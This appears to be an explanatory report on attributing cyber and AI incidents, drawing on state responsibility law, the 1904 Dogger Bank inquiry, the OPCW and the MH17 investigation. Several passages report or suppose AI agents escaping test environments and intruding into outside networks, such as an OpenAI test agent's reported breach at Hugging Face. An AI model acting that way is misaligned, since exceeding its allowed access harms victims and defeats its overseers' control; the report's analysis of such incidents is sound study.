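# Shared, independent and joint attribution of cyber and AI incidents

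## What attribution means and how an incident without a state behind it is recognised

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident, and with what confidence. In computer security the incident is usually an intrusion, in which someone enters a network without permission and copies, alters or destroys what is there. The intruder may be in another country, and the victim's government often has to respond before it knows whether the intruder works for that country's government. For more than a decade, lawyers, companies and research institutes have proposed ways for countries to share the work of attribution. The problem took a new form in 2026, when AI agents (AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction) broke into outside networks that nobody had told them to attack. In one case, an OpenAI test ended in an intrusion at Hugging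 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) imagined the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model and concluded that it would be an international crisis. To defuse such a crisis, both governments would have to believe a finding that no state was behind the intrusion.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

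The Government of the Netherlands, in *International law in cyberspace* (2019), divides attribution into three activities. Technical attribution is the factual investigation into who may have carried out an operation and how certain that identification is. Political attribution is a policy decision to name a state or private actor, publicly or otherwise, without necessarily attaching legal consequences. Legal attribution is the victim state's decision to hold a particular state responsible for breaking an obligation under international law. Two Chinese and two European authors make the same division in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They add that political attribution alone cannot justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take only in response to another state's prior wrong.

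Suppose someone copies patient records from a hospital in country A. Investigators trace the connection to a rented server, the rental to a payment, and the payment to a four-person security firm in country B, whose staff were logged in during the theft. Technical attribution has succeeded, but political attribution is still undecided. A's ministers may prefer to say nothing publicly while they negotiate a trade agreement with B, or may fear that naming the firm would reveal how their intelligence service read its payments. Legal attribution to B is also unresolved. Half of the firm's income comes from B's interior ministry, but A has no evidence showing whether the ministry ordered the theft, tolerated it or learned of it only afterwards.

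The theft of e-mails from the US Democratic National Committee shows how much time can separate the three. Banks (2017) reports in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* that the FBI first warned the committee about hackers linked to the Russian government in September 2015. Private security firms publicly blamed Russian intelligence over the summer and early autumn of 2016. The US government did so on 7 October, but its agencies did not reach a unanimous view that Russian military intelligence had directed the delivery of the e-mails to WikiLeaks until December. Banks thinks that fear of escalation and a wish not to alienate Russia during negotiations over Syria, both unrelated to forensics, probably contributed to the delay.

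Banks writes in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* (2019) that the most advanced states can now identify the machines behind an intrusion without difficulty, but that identifying the people, organisation or state legally responsible remains hard. The US intelligence assessment of January 2017 described attribution as a series of judgments: whether the incident was isolated, who the likely perpetrator was, what the motive might have been, and whether a foreign government had a role in ordering or leading it. An investigation can answer most of these questions without establishing whether a government had such a role.

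### When an act is a state's own

The rules for legal attribution come from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Since a state can act only through people, Milanovic (2020) describes legal attribution as the step by which the law treats some people's conduct as the state's.

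Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, single out two articles as the likeliest bases in cyber cases. Article 4 covers the organs of a state, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies. It also reaches a body without official status if that body depends completely on the state and has no operational autonomy. Under Article 7 the state remains responsible even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that it acts in an official capacity. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another country's power grid without authorisation. If the same officer used his access purely for private gain, the act would be his alone. (Article 5 extends the rule to private bodies that exercise governmental powers under domestic law.)

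Under Article 8, the conduct of private persons and groups, which is normally their own, becomes the state's when they act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. Mačák reads the phrase as three independent tests, so an instruction could suffice without continuing control. Most of the dispute has been about control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control", which Finlay and Payne, in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* (2019), explain as control over each specific operation. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised, hierarchical groups, but the Court has since rejected it. The choice of test matters less than it might for loose groups of hackers, since merely financing a cyberattack or giving the attackers a safe haven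 would not appear to satisfy either one, according to Finlay and Payne. A state can also take on responsibility afterwards by accepting the act as its own.

The hospital in country A can therefore conclude very little about state responsibility from the firm's contract with the interior ministry. If the ministry ran the firm as a mere instrument, Article 4 would apply. If it ordered the theft, Article 8 would apply. If it only bought antivirus software from the firm, the theft is attributable to the four people who committed it.

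Under these rules, an officer's acts are still attributable to his state when he exceeds his orders, but a private group's generally are not. Banks describes a state that tells a private group to plant malware in one country's government networks. If the group turns the malware on a third country instead, that attack is not attributable to the state. It is unsettled how these rules apply to AI agents. Chen and colleagues observe that automated systems obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required. An agent that departs from its instructions resembles the disobedient private group if a private company is running it, but looks much more like the officer at the power grid if a military command is running it. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online legal journal, warns that losing control of agents with orders to attack real targets could lead to escalation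 between states.

### How much proof a state needs

International law has no fixed standard of proof for attributing an operation to a state. The Government of the Netherlands notes that the International Court of Justice has accepted different standards, and considers that the burden of proof varies with the gravity of the alleged breach and of the intended response. For armed self-defence, it expects convincing proof of who conducted or controlled the attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial restatement of the international law of cyber operations, likewise holds that graver accusations call for greater confidence. But according to Banks, it also accepts that a state facing devastating operations may have to act on less evidence than one facing disruption. These two principles conflict in the most severe cases, which involve the gravest accusations and leave the least time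 to respond.

A government also does not have to show its evidence. A United Nations group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that accusations "should be substantiated" but did not say how much evidence would be enough. The US State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that a state judges the facts for itself and has no legal obligation to reveal its evidence before it acts.

A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country still commits a wrongful act itself, even if its judgment was reasonable at the time. If it waits until it is sure, its countermeasures may look like punishment, which international law forbids. To ease this dilemma, Finlay and Payne would tie the standard for attribution to the remedy. They would set a strict test before any use of force and a much lower one for legal and diplomatic redress, where a host state could be strictly liable for attacks launched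 from its territory. The lower test would help victims of a well-hidden state operation, but it would also make some governments liable for incidents in which they had no part.

All of these standards concern accusing a state, and there is no matching standard for clearing one. None is necessary in law, because conduct that fits none of the articles is not attributed to the state. In a diplomatic crisis, however, the state may well be presumed responsible.

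### Traffic from a country's networks, and the duty of diligence

The first trace that a victim finds is often an internet address, which can point to the wrong country. John Carlin, a former US assistant attorney general quoted in Banks's 2017 article, gave the example of an attacker in Eastern Europe who takes over computers in the Middle East and uses them to attack an American target, creating the false impression that people in the Middle East were responsible. Even when investigators find the right machine, they may not know who controlled it. A state can also fake another state's addresses. Governmental experts at the United Nations therefore agreed that the origin of an activity in a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state, a caution reproduced in UNIDIR's *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019). If the server in the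 hospital case had been in country C, A would have learned almost nothing about whether C's government was involved.

C might still have a duty to help A. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must act once it knows that others are using its territory against the rights of another state. Lawyers call this the duty of due diligence. The Dutch government applies it to cyber activities that a state knows of or should know of, whoever is behind them. A could ask C to shut down the server before anyone had established whether a state was responsible. The duty applies only if the harm is sufficiently serious, and C need only do what is reasonable. Some governments deny that the duty is binding in its own right. According to another article in Just Security, the duty arguably extends to harm from AI agents that a state allows companies to develop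 or deploy on its territory, including harm caused by a malfunction.

A government can therefore be innocent of an intrusion and still be liable for letting it continue. This gives it a reason to be cautious about disclosing when it first knew of the intrusion, even if an early and full account would clear it of carrying it out.

### An incident caused by no state

An incident has no state behind it if no government ordered, directed or controlled it, whether the cause was a criminal, a fault or an AI agent acting outside its instructions. If a military's own AI agent strays from its target, the incident does have a state behind it, because a state was operating the agent. This definition closely follows the legal tests, so a government that funded or sheltered the operator may not be legally responsible for the incident but still look guilty to the victim.

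Identifying the operators does not show whether a state directed them. In the hospital case, A has the names of four people but must still rule out that an official gave the order in conversation, or that one of the ministry's routine payments was the fee. States use private proxies because the result resembles private crime, so A would expect to find no link to the government whether or not B was involved. B holds most of the records that could settle the question. It may refuse to open them even if it is innocent, because they would expose its other contracts and its sources and methods, the secret means by which intelligence services gather information.

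When investigators report no sign of a government, their finding is therefore only as reliable as their access to the evidence. A positive explanation of the cause is stronger evidence that no state was involved. For an AI agent, this could include logs of the task a person gave it, how it reached the victim and why it took what it did. At Hugging Face, for instance, the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking-test problems. But the operator has the fullest logs, and a suspicious government may doubt that they are complete or genuine. The finding will come with a confidence level, such as low, moderate or high, which will rarely amount to proof.

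### Four intervals

Time to recognition is the time from the start of an incident until the affected governments accept an account of its cause. It has four parts. In the invented case below, an AI agent that a software firm in country B uses to test its own products accidentally enters the network of a port in country A.

| Interval | What ends it | Days taken | Day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The port's staff notice the intrusion | 4 | 4 |
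| Connecting | The firm matches the port's evidence with its own logs | 11 | 15 |
| Judging | Investigators conclude, with moderate confidence, that no government was involved | 21 | 36 |
| Accepting | The governments of A and B both accept that conclusion | 60 | 96 |

The time each stage takes differs from case to case. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 hit more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries within a day, so detection was almost immediate, but the United States did not attribute it to North Korea until December. Finlay and Payne quote the US homeland security adviser's explanation that getting the attribution right mattered more than doing it fast. In the Hugging Face case, there was a visible delay in connecting the incident to its source. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* counts roughly ten days between the agent's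 reported escape from its test environment and OpenAI's recognition that its own test was the source.

Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify others before it knows whether a criminal, a state or a laboratory's test was responsible. Governments may also have to act before they know, with larger consequences. In the port example, A could retaliate against B on day 10, five days before the firm knew that its own agent was involved.

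Governments and outside experts have proposed or tried four kinds of arrangement that might shorten these intervals. The first is an independent attribution body, which Shany and Schmitt define as a multinational and diverse entity responsible for identifying the state or non-state actors involved in an operation. It would mainly shorten judging, and acceptance too if governments trusted it. The second is a joint statement, in which several governments name the same culprit. It should speed acceptance, at least among those governments and their friends. The third is a shared forensic standard, which should shorten connecting, because a victim and an operator can compare their records quickly only if both have kept them in a comparable form. The fourth is a hotline between rivals, which could shorten connecting and acceptance by letting A quickly ask B about the intrusion and B quickly answer.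 The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021) encourages such consultation between victim states and states of suspected origin.

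## The Dogger Bank inquiry of 1904 and later international fact-finding bodies

States used independent commissions to establish the cause of international incidents long before computer networks existed. The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 set the first general rules for such commissions. The year before, an explosion had sunk the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour. Lebow (1978), in *Accidentes y crisis*, writes that many naval officers at first blamed a fire in a coal bunker next to the ship's magazine. Influential American newspapers presented the explosion as Spanish sabotage, an American naval court found an external cause, and the United States and Spain went to war.

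### The commissions of 1899

Fyodor Martens, the Russian diplomat who introduced the provisions on inquiry at The Hague, wanted a voluntary procedure. According to Shany and Schmitt, he expected it to prevent inflammatory disinformation about the cause of a dispute and to give governments time to settle it.

The rules are six short articles of the 1899 *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*. They recommend an inquiry only for disputes about facts "involving neither honour nor vital interests". The two governments create each commission by special agreement, which defines the facts to be examined and the commissioners' powers. Both governments promise to supply evidence "as fully as they may think possible", which lets each decide what to withhold. The report may contain only a statement of facts, and the governments keep "entire freedom" over what to do about it.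 Russia's delegation had proposed that commissions should also examine responsibility. Martens was unenthusiastic because he thought this might trespass on arbitration, but he conceded that two states could agree to it in a particular case, as Britain and Russia did in 1904.

### The shooting and the ultimatum

In October 1904 Russia, which was losing a naval war against Japan, sent its Baltic fleet under Vice-Admiral Rozhestvensky on a voyage of more than 10,000 miles to the Far East. There were rumours of an ambush from the start. Lebow traces many of them to the informants of a Russian officer in Copenhagen, who were anxious to justify the money spent on them and reported suspicious vessels in Norwegian and Danish harbours.

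On the evening of 21 October the transport *Kamchatka*, which had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish ship and some other vessels. Its commander then signalled by wireless that torpedo boats were attacking him on all sides. Rozhestvensky calculated that the same boats could reach him at about one in the morning. At roughly that hour his battleships came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull at the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. The leader of the fishing fleet sent up a green rocket to tell his boats on which side to trawl, which alarmed the Russian officers. Their lookouts then took an unlit vessel for a torpedo boat. The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes, killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank the trawler *Crane* and sailed on.

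Four days later the British cabinet approved an ultimatum requiring the Russian fleet to stop at Vigo, in Spain, and put ashore the officers responsible. Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, put the chance of war at one in two, and by that night the Royal Navy had 28 battleships and 44 cruisers around Gibraltar. Russia's foreign minister called the terms humiliating. Rozhestvensky reported that two torpedo boats had attacked him and that the trawlers appeared to be their accomplices.

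In Lebow's account, the main obstacle was Britain's demand that its own officers take part in the investigation. Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, suggested an international inquiry instead. The Tsar could accept such an inquiry with less embarrassment because he had promoted international arbitration at The Hague. As a precaution, his foreign minister presented the idea to him as his own.

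| Date | Event | Days since the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 1904 | Russian battleships fire on the trawlers | 0 |
| 26 October | Britain delivers its ultimatum | 4 |
| 28 October | The Tsar accepts an international inquiry | 6 |
| 25 November | Britain and Russia sign the agreement creating the commission | 34 |
| 13 February 1905 | Both governments present their closing arguments | 114 |
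| 26 February | The commission's report | 127 |

### The commission and its evidence

The *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), in the UK Treaty Series, provided for a commission of five members. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each supplied a senior naval officer. These four were to choose the fifth member by agreement, and the seat went to an Austro-Hungarian admiral. The commission decided by majority, so neither Britain nor Russia could block a finding alone. Its mandate was wider than the 1899 rules envisaged, because the two governments asked it to report where responsibility lay and how far anyone responsible was to blame. Lemnitzer (2016), in *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident*, argues that critics misunderstand the tradition when they regard the Hague commissions as pure fact-finders.

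The hearings opened in Paris in January 1905 and resembled a trial. The Conversation's *Churkin's promise* reports that Russia sent four officers, British fishermen testified, and each side cross-examined the other's witnesses and experts. Roger Keyes, then working in British naval intelligence, also gave evidence, according to the Archives Hub's catalogue of the *Keyes Papers*. The captain of a British steamer, the *Zero*, had passed every division of the fleet on the afternoon before the shooting, and his description of the ships largely agreed with Rozhestvensky's report. The commissioners also learned that another Russian admiral had come across the same trawlers earlier that night, seen by searchlight that they were harmless, and continued on his way.

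Britain argued in closing that there had been no torpedo boat, and that the Russians had opened fire without justification and then failed to control the firing. The Spectator (1905) summarised Russia's case as being that the officers had been carrying out legitimate military duties and deserved no blame.

### What the admirals found

In *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905), Choate sent Washington a translation of the full report. A majority of the five commissioners concluded that there had been no torpedo boats among or near the trawlers, that opening fire "was not justifiable", and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. The Russian commissioner dissented, maintaining that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. All five agreed that the trawlers had committed no hostile act.

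It is hard to prove that a ship was absent on a foggy night, and the majority's conclusion was easier to believe because the commissioners could suggest what the lookouts had seen instead. Several shells had hit the Russian cruiser *Aurora*. The commissioners inferred that those aboard the flagship may have mistaken it for an enemy, having seen it from astern and apparently showing no light. They offered this as a supposition and admitted that they could not explain why the firing to port had continued.

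The findings also left Russia much of its dignity. The majority thought that the admiral's standing orders were not excessive in wartime. The commissioners agreed unanimously that he had done everything he could to keep his ships from firing on trawlers once he recognised them. They also agreed that, when the firing stopped, the danger to his ships was uncertain enough to explain why he sailed on. The majority regretted only that he had not told anyone, as he passed Dover, that the trawlers needed help. The commissioners ended their report by declaring that its findings cast no discredit on his military qualities or his humanity. Russia accepted the report and paid £65,000, or about $300,000 according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*.

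### Why it worked

Both governments wanted to avoid war. Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, favoured better relations with Russia, and the king came to fear that a war would benefit only Germany. Russia was already fighting one naval war and was poorly placed to fight another. France was Russia's ally and had just settled its differences with Britain, so it had good reason to mediate. But the British fleet also put Russia under heavy pressure, and a victim without a navy at Gibraltar might have waited much longer for the Tsar's consent.

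Everyone knew whose ships had fired, so the commissioners did not face the most difficult question in a cyber case, which is who was responsible. Under the modern rules, the shooting would count as Russia's act whether or not anyone in St Petersburg had wanted it. The commissioners only had to establish what had happened during one night and why, and they could question both people who had fired and people who had been fired on. They also cleared Japan, which Russia had accused of attacking its ships.

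The report was easier to accept because it was mild. A newspaper quoted in the Gisborne Times' *North Sea Commission* (1905) called it "diplomatically designed" to end the matter quietly. The report did not alienate the British either. The Spectator thought the admirals had faced the inconvenient facts and done justice to the case.

The immediate danger of war passed on the sixth day, when the Tsar agreed to an inquiry, four months before anyone knew its findings. Contemporaries credited the commission with preventing a war, but the promise of an inquiry had already given both governments a reason to wait, which was the second of Martens's purposes. A slow investigation can therefore still defuse a crisis if the two sides agree to it quickly.

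The model did not spread far. Russia tried in 1907 to lift the formal restriction to facts, but other delegations feared that this would prepare the ground for an international criminal court. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists only four later cases, all concerning ships, the last in 1962. Larger conflicts led to a different kind of inquiry. *Commissions of Inquiry and the Jus ad Bellum* includes the Lytton inquiry into Japan's military action in Manchuria in 1931. Japan was not seeking a way to end the dispute, and it rejected the findings and left the League of Nations.

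### Chemical weapons and the veto

States created a permanent body for chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 convention that bans them. Its inspectors make routine visits, and a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection". For a long time, however, international experts investigating an attack had no mandate to name the attacker. The team that the UN Secretary-General sent to Syria in 2013 could determine only whether chemical weapons had been used.

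The Security Council later created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, a temporary body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected those findings and in November 2017 ended the Mechanism's mandate by vetoing its renewal.

Britain then took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Boris Johnson, the foreign secretary, told its members in June 2018 that its experts could establish where and when an attack had happened but not who was responsible. He argued that the members could change this without amending the convention. The next day the members authorised the OPCW's staff, by majority vote, to identify those responsible, and the staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team for Syria. The same decision allows the director-general to help any member that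 asks to identify the perpetrators of a suspected chemical attack on its own territory. The team later blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks. Russia rejected these conclusions too, but this time it could not close the team down.

Neither body had much power to compel states. Members of the convention have a duty to cooperate, and the Security Council can in principle punish a state that obstructs its investigators, but the investigators could not force Syria to let them into an air base. Moving the work to the OPCW protected the investigation from the veto but did not make Russia or the Syrian government of the time accept the result.

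The OPCW also took on a smaller task in 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March. Within eight days, Britain identified the substance as Novichok, a type developed by Russia, and then asked the OPCW to check. Russia, which denied involvement, had itself called for Britain to bring in the organisation. Thirty-nine days after the poisoning, the OPCW published a summary confirming Britain's identification. By then, about twenty of Britain's partners had decided to expel more than a hundred Russian diplomats. Shany and Schmitt infer that Britain wanted the OPCW's credibility and did not need its laboratories. The check may have made the accusation more persuasive to other countries, but it came too late to make Britain's allies accept it sooner.

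### Physical and digital evidence

Shany and Schmitt regard arms control as a useful comparison for cyber operations because in both fields states act behind national-security secrecy and investigators need scientific expertise. The comparison holds for some of the investigative work. As at Salisbury, a trusted laboratory could confirm one technical point without having to accuse anyone. For example, it could establish whether the software found in a victim's network matches a copy held by the suspected operator.

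The evidence is less helpful. Impurities in a chemical sample may show where it was made, and the convention requires inspectors to report such clues. But malicious software can be copied perfectly, and a victim or bystander who obtains a copy can use it against someone else. Logs are easy to alter. If someone recorded a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents) when the log was made, investigators can detect later changes, but they cannot tell from the hash whether the original log was truthful.

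Access to evidence is also a problem. The damaged trawlers were in British hands, and their crews could travel to Paris. But in the earlier example of an AI agent that strays from a software firm in country B into a port's network in country A, the port has only part of the evidence. The agent's instructions are on the firm's servers in B and may be routinely deleted within days. No treaty gives international inspectors a right to enter the firm's premises.

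There is also no cyber equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty bans a whole class of weapon, so any confirmed use by a member is a breach, and a majority of members at its conference could widen the inspectors' mandate. Several later proposals for a cyber attribution body nevertheless took arms control agencies as their model.

A commission like the one in Paris would need much less. A and B could appoint one expert each, agree on three from other countries, and ask them only whether anyone in B's government had directed the agent into the port. The panel could hear the firm's engineers and the port's staff, and an early agreement to convene it might restrain both governments while it worked. The panel would still depend on B's willingness to produce its records. The 1904 agreement had the same weakness, since it obliged each side to supply evidence only "to the utmost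 extent which they may find possible". Russia could tolerate being fairly open about a confused night at sea, but B might have to open its intelligence service's files to show that it had given no order.

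## The MH17 Joint Investigation Team

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where the Ukrainian army was fighting separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic (DPR). All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. The separatists and Russia, which backed them, denied any part in it, and Russia blamed Ukraine. In the Dogger Bank case everyone had known whose ships fired, but the MH17 investigators had to establish whose missile it was, without help from the state under suspicion.

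### A team of police and prosecutors

European treaties allow police and prosecutors from two or more countries to form a joint investigation team (JIT) for a specific purpose and a limited period, which they can extend. The members share evidence directly, without a formal request for each item. In some countries investigating judges also take part, but a JIT cannot try anyone. Any trial takes place in a member's national courts, and the team has no power over countries that have not joined it.

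Ukraine and eleven countries that had lost citizens agreed on the idea of a joint investigation team at The Hague on 28 July 2014, Rappler reported, but the team they formed was smaller. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine signed the agreement on 7 August, with Malaysia participating, according to Landelijk Parket's *Joint investigation into Flight MH17* (2014), a statement by Dutch prosecutors. Malaysia later became a full member.

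The team had to find out who was responsible and collect evidence for prosecuting them that every member's courts would accept. The aircraft had crashed on Ukrainian territory, and Ukraine's intelligence service held recordings of the separatists' telephone calls. But Ukraine was also fighting in the war, and Russia blamed it for the crash. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service explains that the other members therefore agreed to validate the evidence and results continuously. Dutch and Australian investigators kept a permanent field office in Ukraine until February 2022.

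The Dutch Safety Board ran a separate inquiry into the technical cause. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, such inquiries aim to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame. Ukraine delegated the inquiry to the Netherlands. Russia had a representative in it, but never had one in the JIT. In October 2015 the Board concluded that the warhead of a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, had exploded beside the cockpit. It placed the launch within an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine but did not determine who fired the missile. It also criticised Ukraine for not closing the airspace over the fighting.

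### The vetoed tribunal

Malaysia asked the UN Security Council in July 2015 to create an international criminal tribunal for MH17. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour, three abstained and Russia vetoed the proposal. The Russian ambassador argued that a tribunal would be premature and doubted that it would be impartial. The veto mattered because the Council could have obliged every UN member, including Russia, to cooperate with the tribunal.

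In July 2017 the five JIT countries chose a Dutch trial instead. Matta (2017), in *Three Years After MH17, One Step Closer to Justice*, found this unsurprising because most of the victims were Dutch and the Netherlands had led the investigation. Ukraine transferred its jurisdiction over the crime to the Netherlands, so Dutch prosecutors could act for victims of every nationality. The prosecutors still could not make Russia hand over documents or suspects.

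| Date | Event | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2014 | A missile destroys flight MH17 | – |
| 7 August 2014 | Four countries sign the JIT agreement | 3 weeks |
| 29 July 2015 | Russia vetoes an international tribunal | 1 year |
| 13 October 2015 | The Dutch Safety Board reports on the technical cause | 1 year 2 months |
| 28 September 2016 | The JIT identifies the launch site and concludes that the launcher came from Russia | 2 years 2 months |
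| 24 May 2018 | The JIT names the Russian brigade that owned the launcher | 3 years 10 months |
| 19 June 2019 | Dutch prosecutors name four suspects | 4 years 11 months |
| 9 March 2020 | The trial opens | 5 years 7 months |
| 17 November 2022 | The court convicts three men and acquits the fourth | 8 years 4 months |
| 8 February 2023 | The JIT reports on others who may have been involved | 8 years 6 months |
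| May 2025 | The ICAO Council finds that Russia broke aviation law | 10 years 9 months |
| 9 July 2025 | The European Court of Human Rights holds Russia responsible | 10 years 11 months |
| 18 September 2025 | Russia appeals against the ICAO decision | 11 years 2 months |
| 29 June 2026 | Russia files its written case in the appeal | 11 years 11 months |

### The evidence and how experts checked it

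The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) summarises the evidence and experts' tests of it. To identify the type of weapon, the judges relied on fragments that investigators had recovered from bodies or found embedded in the wreckage, since those must have come from the explosion. One fragment, from a crew member's body, had part of a bow-tie shape unique to the newer Buk warhead. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, objected that the fragment weighed only 5.7 grams, while such bow-ties weigh 8.1 grams. But after a test explosion of a complete missile, some of the bow-ties weighed as little as 2.5 grams.

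Ukraine had Buks too, so the fragments could not show who had fired. To find the launch site, the court started with photographs of a smoke trail. A resident of Torez took some of them from a balcony at 16:25. The Netherlands Forensic Institute examined the camera and memory card for signs of tampering, and the Dutch meteorological institute verified the time. Another person, whom investigators never identified, photographed the trail from the town of Snizhne. Using landmarks in the pictures, the court found that the two lines of sight crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory. Satellite images of a field there showed a scorched patch and wide vehicle tracks that had appeared between 16 and 20 July.

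A former separatist fighter, known in court as M58, had been standing near that field. He described hearing a tracked vehicle, watching a missile rise and then seeing a Buk launcher with one missile missing. He said the fighters around him were overjoyed until they realised they had hit a passenger aircraft. His account of times and distances changed between interviews, and the defence used a psychologist's report to argue that he was unreliable. The judges gave the times and distances little weight but accepted the core of his story, because he had never wavered on it and because the investigators had confirmed his service with the separatists, partly from information that was not public. Defence lawyers had also questioned him for several days.

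The court traced the launcher's journey to establish whose it was. Photographs and videos from 17 July showed a Buk on a trailer behind a white Volvo lorry, passing through several towns on the way from Donetsk to Snizhne, and later driving south towards the field under its own power. One video showed four missiles on the launcher, and another, filmed in Luhansk early the next morning, showed one missing. In calls intercepted by Ukrainian intelligence on the morning of the 17th, separatists discussed taking a Buk to "Pervomaiske". Records from mobile phone masts showed the escorts' telephones moving along the same route. Prosecution and defence both accepted that such records cannot pinpoint a telephone, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022). That precision was unnecessary because the videos fixed the launcher's position.

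By November 2014, Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available images, had traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade in Kursk by matching its markings with footage of a Russian convoy. The JIT named the same brigade three and a half years later, after making its own comparison. It also obtained the brigade's transport orders, which showed three convoys leaving Kursk for the Ukrainian border in June and July 2014.

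### Russia's objections and the court's replies

Only one defendant, Oleg Pulatov, sent lawyers to the trial. They argued that Ukraine's intelligence service had steered the prosecution from the start and supplied much of its evidence. The court replied that the prosecutors had conducted their own investigation, had openly identified the evidence that came from Ukraine and had checked it because of its source. Experts from countries outside the conflict had found no sign of tampering. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have forged so many kinds of evidence, so quickly and consistently, without leaving a trace.

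Pulatov's lawyers did not dispute that the recorded calls were genuine. Pulatov himself said the speakers had invented a working Buk to mislead the Ukrainians listening in. The court considered this totally implausible because bystanders had filmed the launcher and it had fired a missile.

Almaz-Antey had calculated a different launch site, near the village of Zaroshchenske. The judges acknowledged that nobody knew the weapon better, but they did not regard the company as independent. It was under sanctions connected with the crash and belonged to the Russian state, which had repeatedly presented material about MH17 that was forged or showed clear signs of tampering. The judges did not reject the company's findings on those grounds alone, but asked whether other experts could reproduce the calculation. Specialists from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the Belgian Royal Military Academy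 agreed that the company's methods were not transparent enough for that.

The defence also proposed that a Ukrainian crew had fired at an Air India aircraft and hit MH17 by mistake. The judges found that the Air India flight was already far out of range. The launcher's radar would have been pointing east towards that flight while MH17 approached from the north-west, so no signal could have bounced off MH17 to guide the missile.

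After the verdict, Sputnik (2022), a Russian state outlet, reported the Russian foreign ministry's complaint that the court had not properly examined why Ukraine left its airspace open. The Dutch Safety Board had already examined that question and faulted Ukraine. Why the airspace was open is relevant to whether the flight should have been there, but not to who fired.

The court criticised the prosecutors and did not simply accept whatever the JIT gave it, though a Russian critic could still call the judges biased. Six months before the verdict, the prosecutors had put an interactive presentation of their evidence online, without the defence's arguments and in "blatant disregard" of an order the judges had just made. The court ruled that this broke the principles of due process but had not made the trial unfair. It also rejected the prosecutors' theory that the four men had formed a close-knit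 group, and it acquitted Pulatov for lack of proof that he had any say over the launcher.

### From three men to a state

The court sentenced Igor Girkin, Sergei Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko to life imprisonment in their absence. Dubinskiy and Kharchenko had organised the launcher's transport and protection. The judges could not establish that Girkin, who commanded the DPR's forces, had known about this Buk before it fired. They held him responsible because he could have decided whether his men used it and because he accepted such attacks. They concluded that the crew had probably mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft. Who the crew were, and who ordered them to fire, remained unknown.

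The court also had to examine Russia's role to decide whether the defendants could claim a soldier's immunity. It found that Russia had exercised "overall control" over the DPR since mid-May 2014 by supplying weapons and money, influencing senior appointments and coordinating military action. This control made the war international, but it was not enough to attribute the DPR's acts to Russia under the law of state responsibility, for which the International Court of Justice requires the stricter "effective control". The defendants still had no immunity, because Russia denied that they belonged to its forces.

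The team reported "strong indications" that President Putin had decided to supply the separatists with heavier air defences (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, *JIT MH17*, 2023). Investigators did not know whether the request put to him had mentioned a Buk. They had the names of three officers who might have been the launcher's crew or their supervisors, but they had no second source and did not publish the names. The evidence did not meet the standard for further prosecutions, and the head of the Dutch criminal investigation department said that any more evidence would have to come from Russia.

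Other bodies ruled on Russia's own responsibility without waiting for the missile crew to be identified. In May 2025 the ICAO Council, in a case brought by the Netherlands and Australia, found that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Two months later the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths. According to the court's *Q&A* (2025), the judges found that whoever fired the missile had taken no measures to verify the target, and that Russia had disclosed fabricated information and obstructed the inquiry. The court could not force Russia to open its files, but the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) lists Russia's failure to investigate and cooperate as a violation of the right to life in itself.

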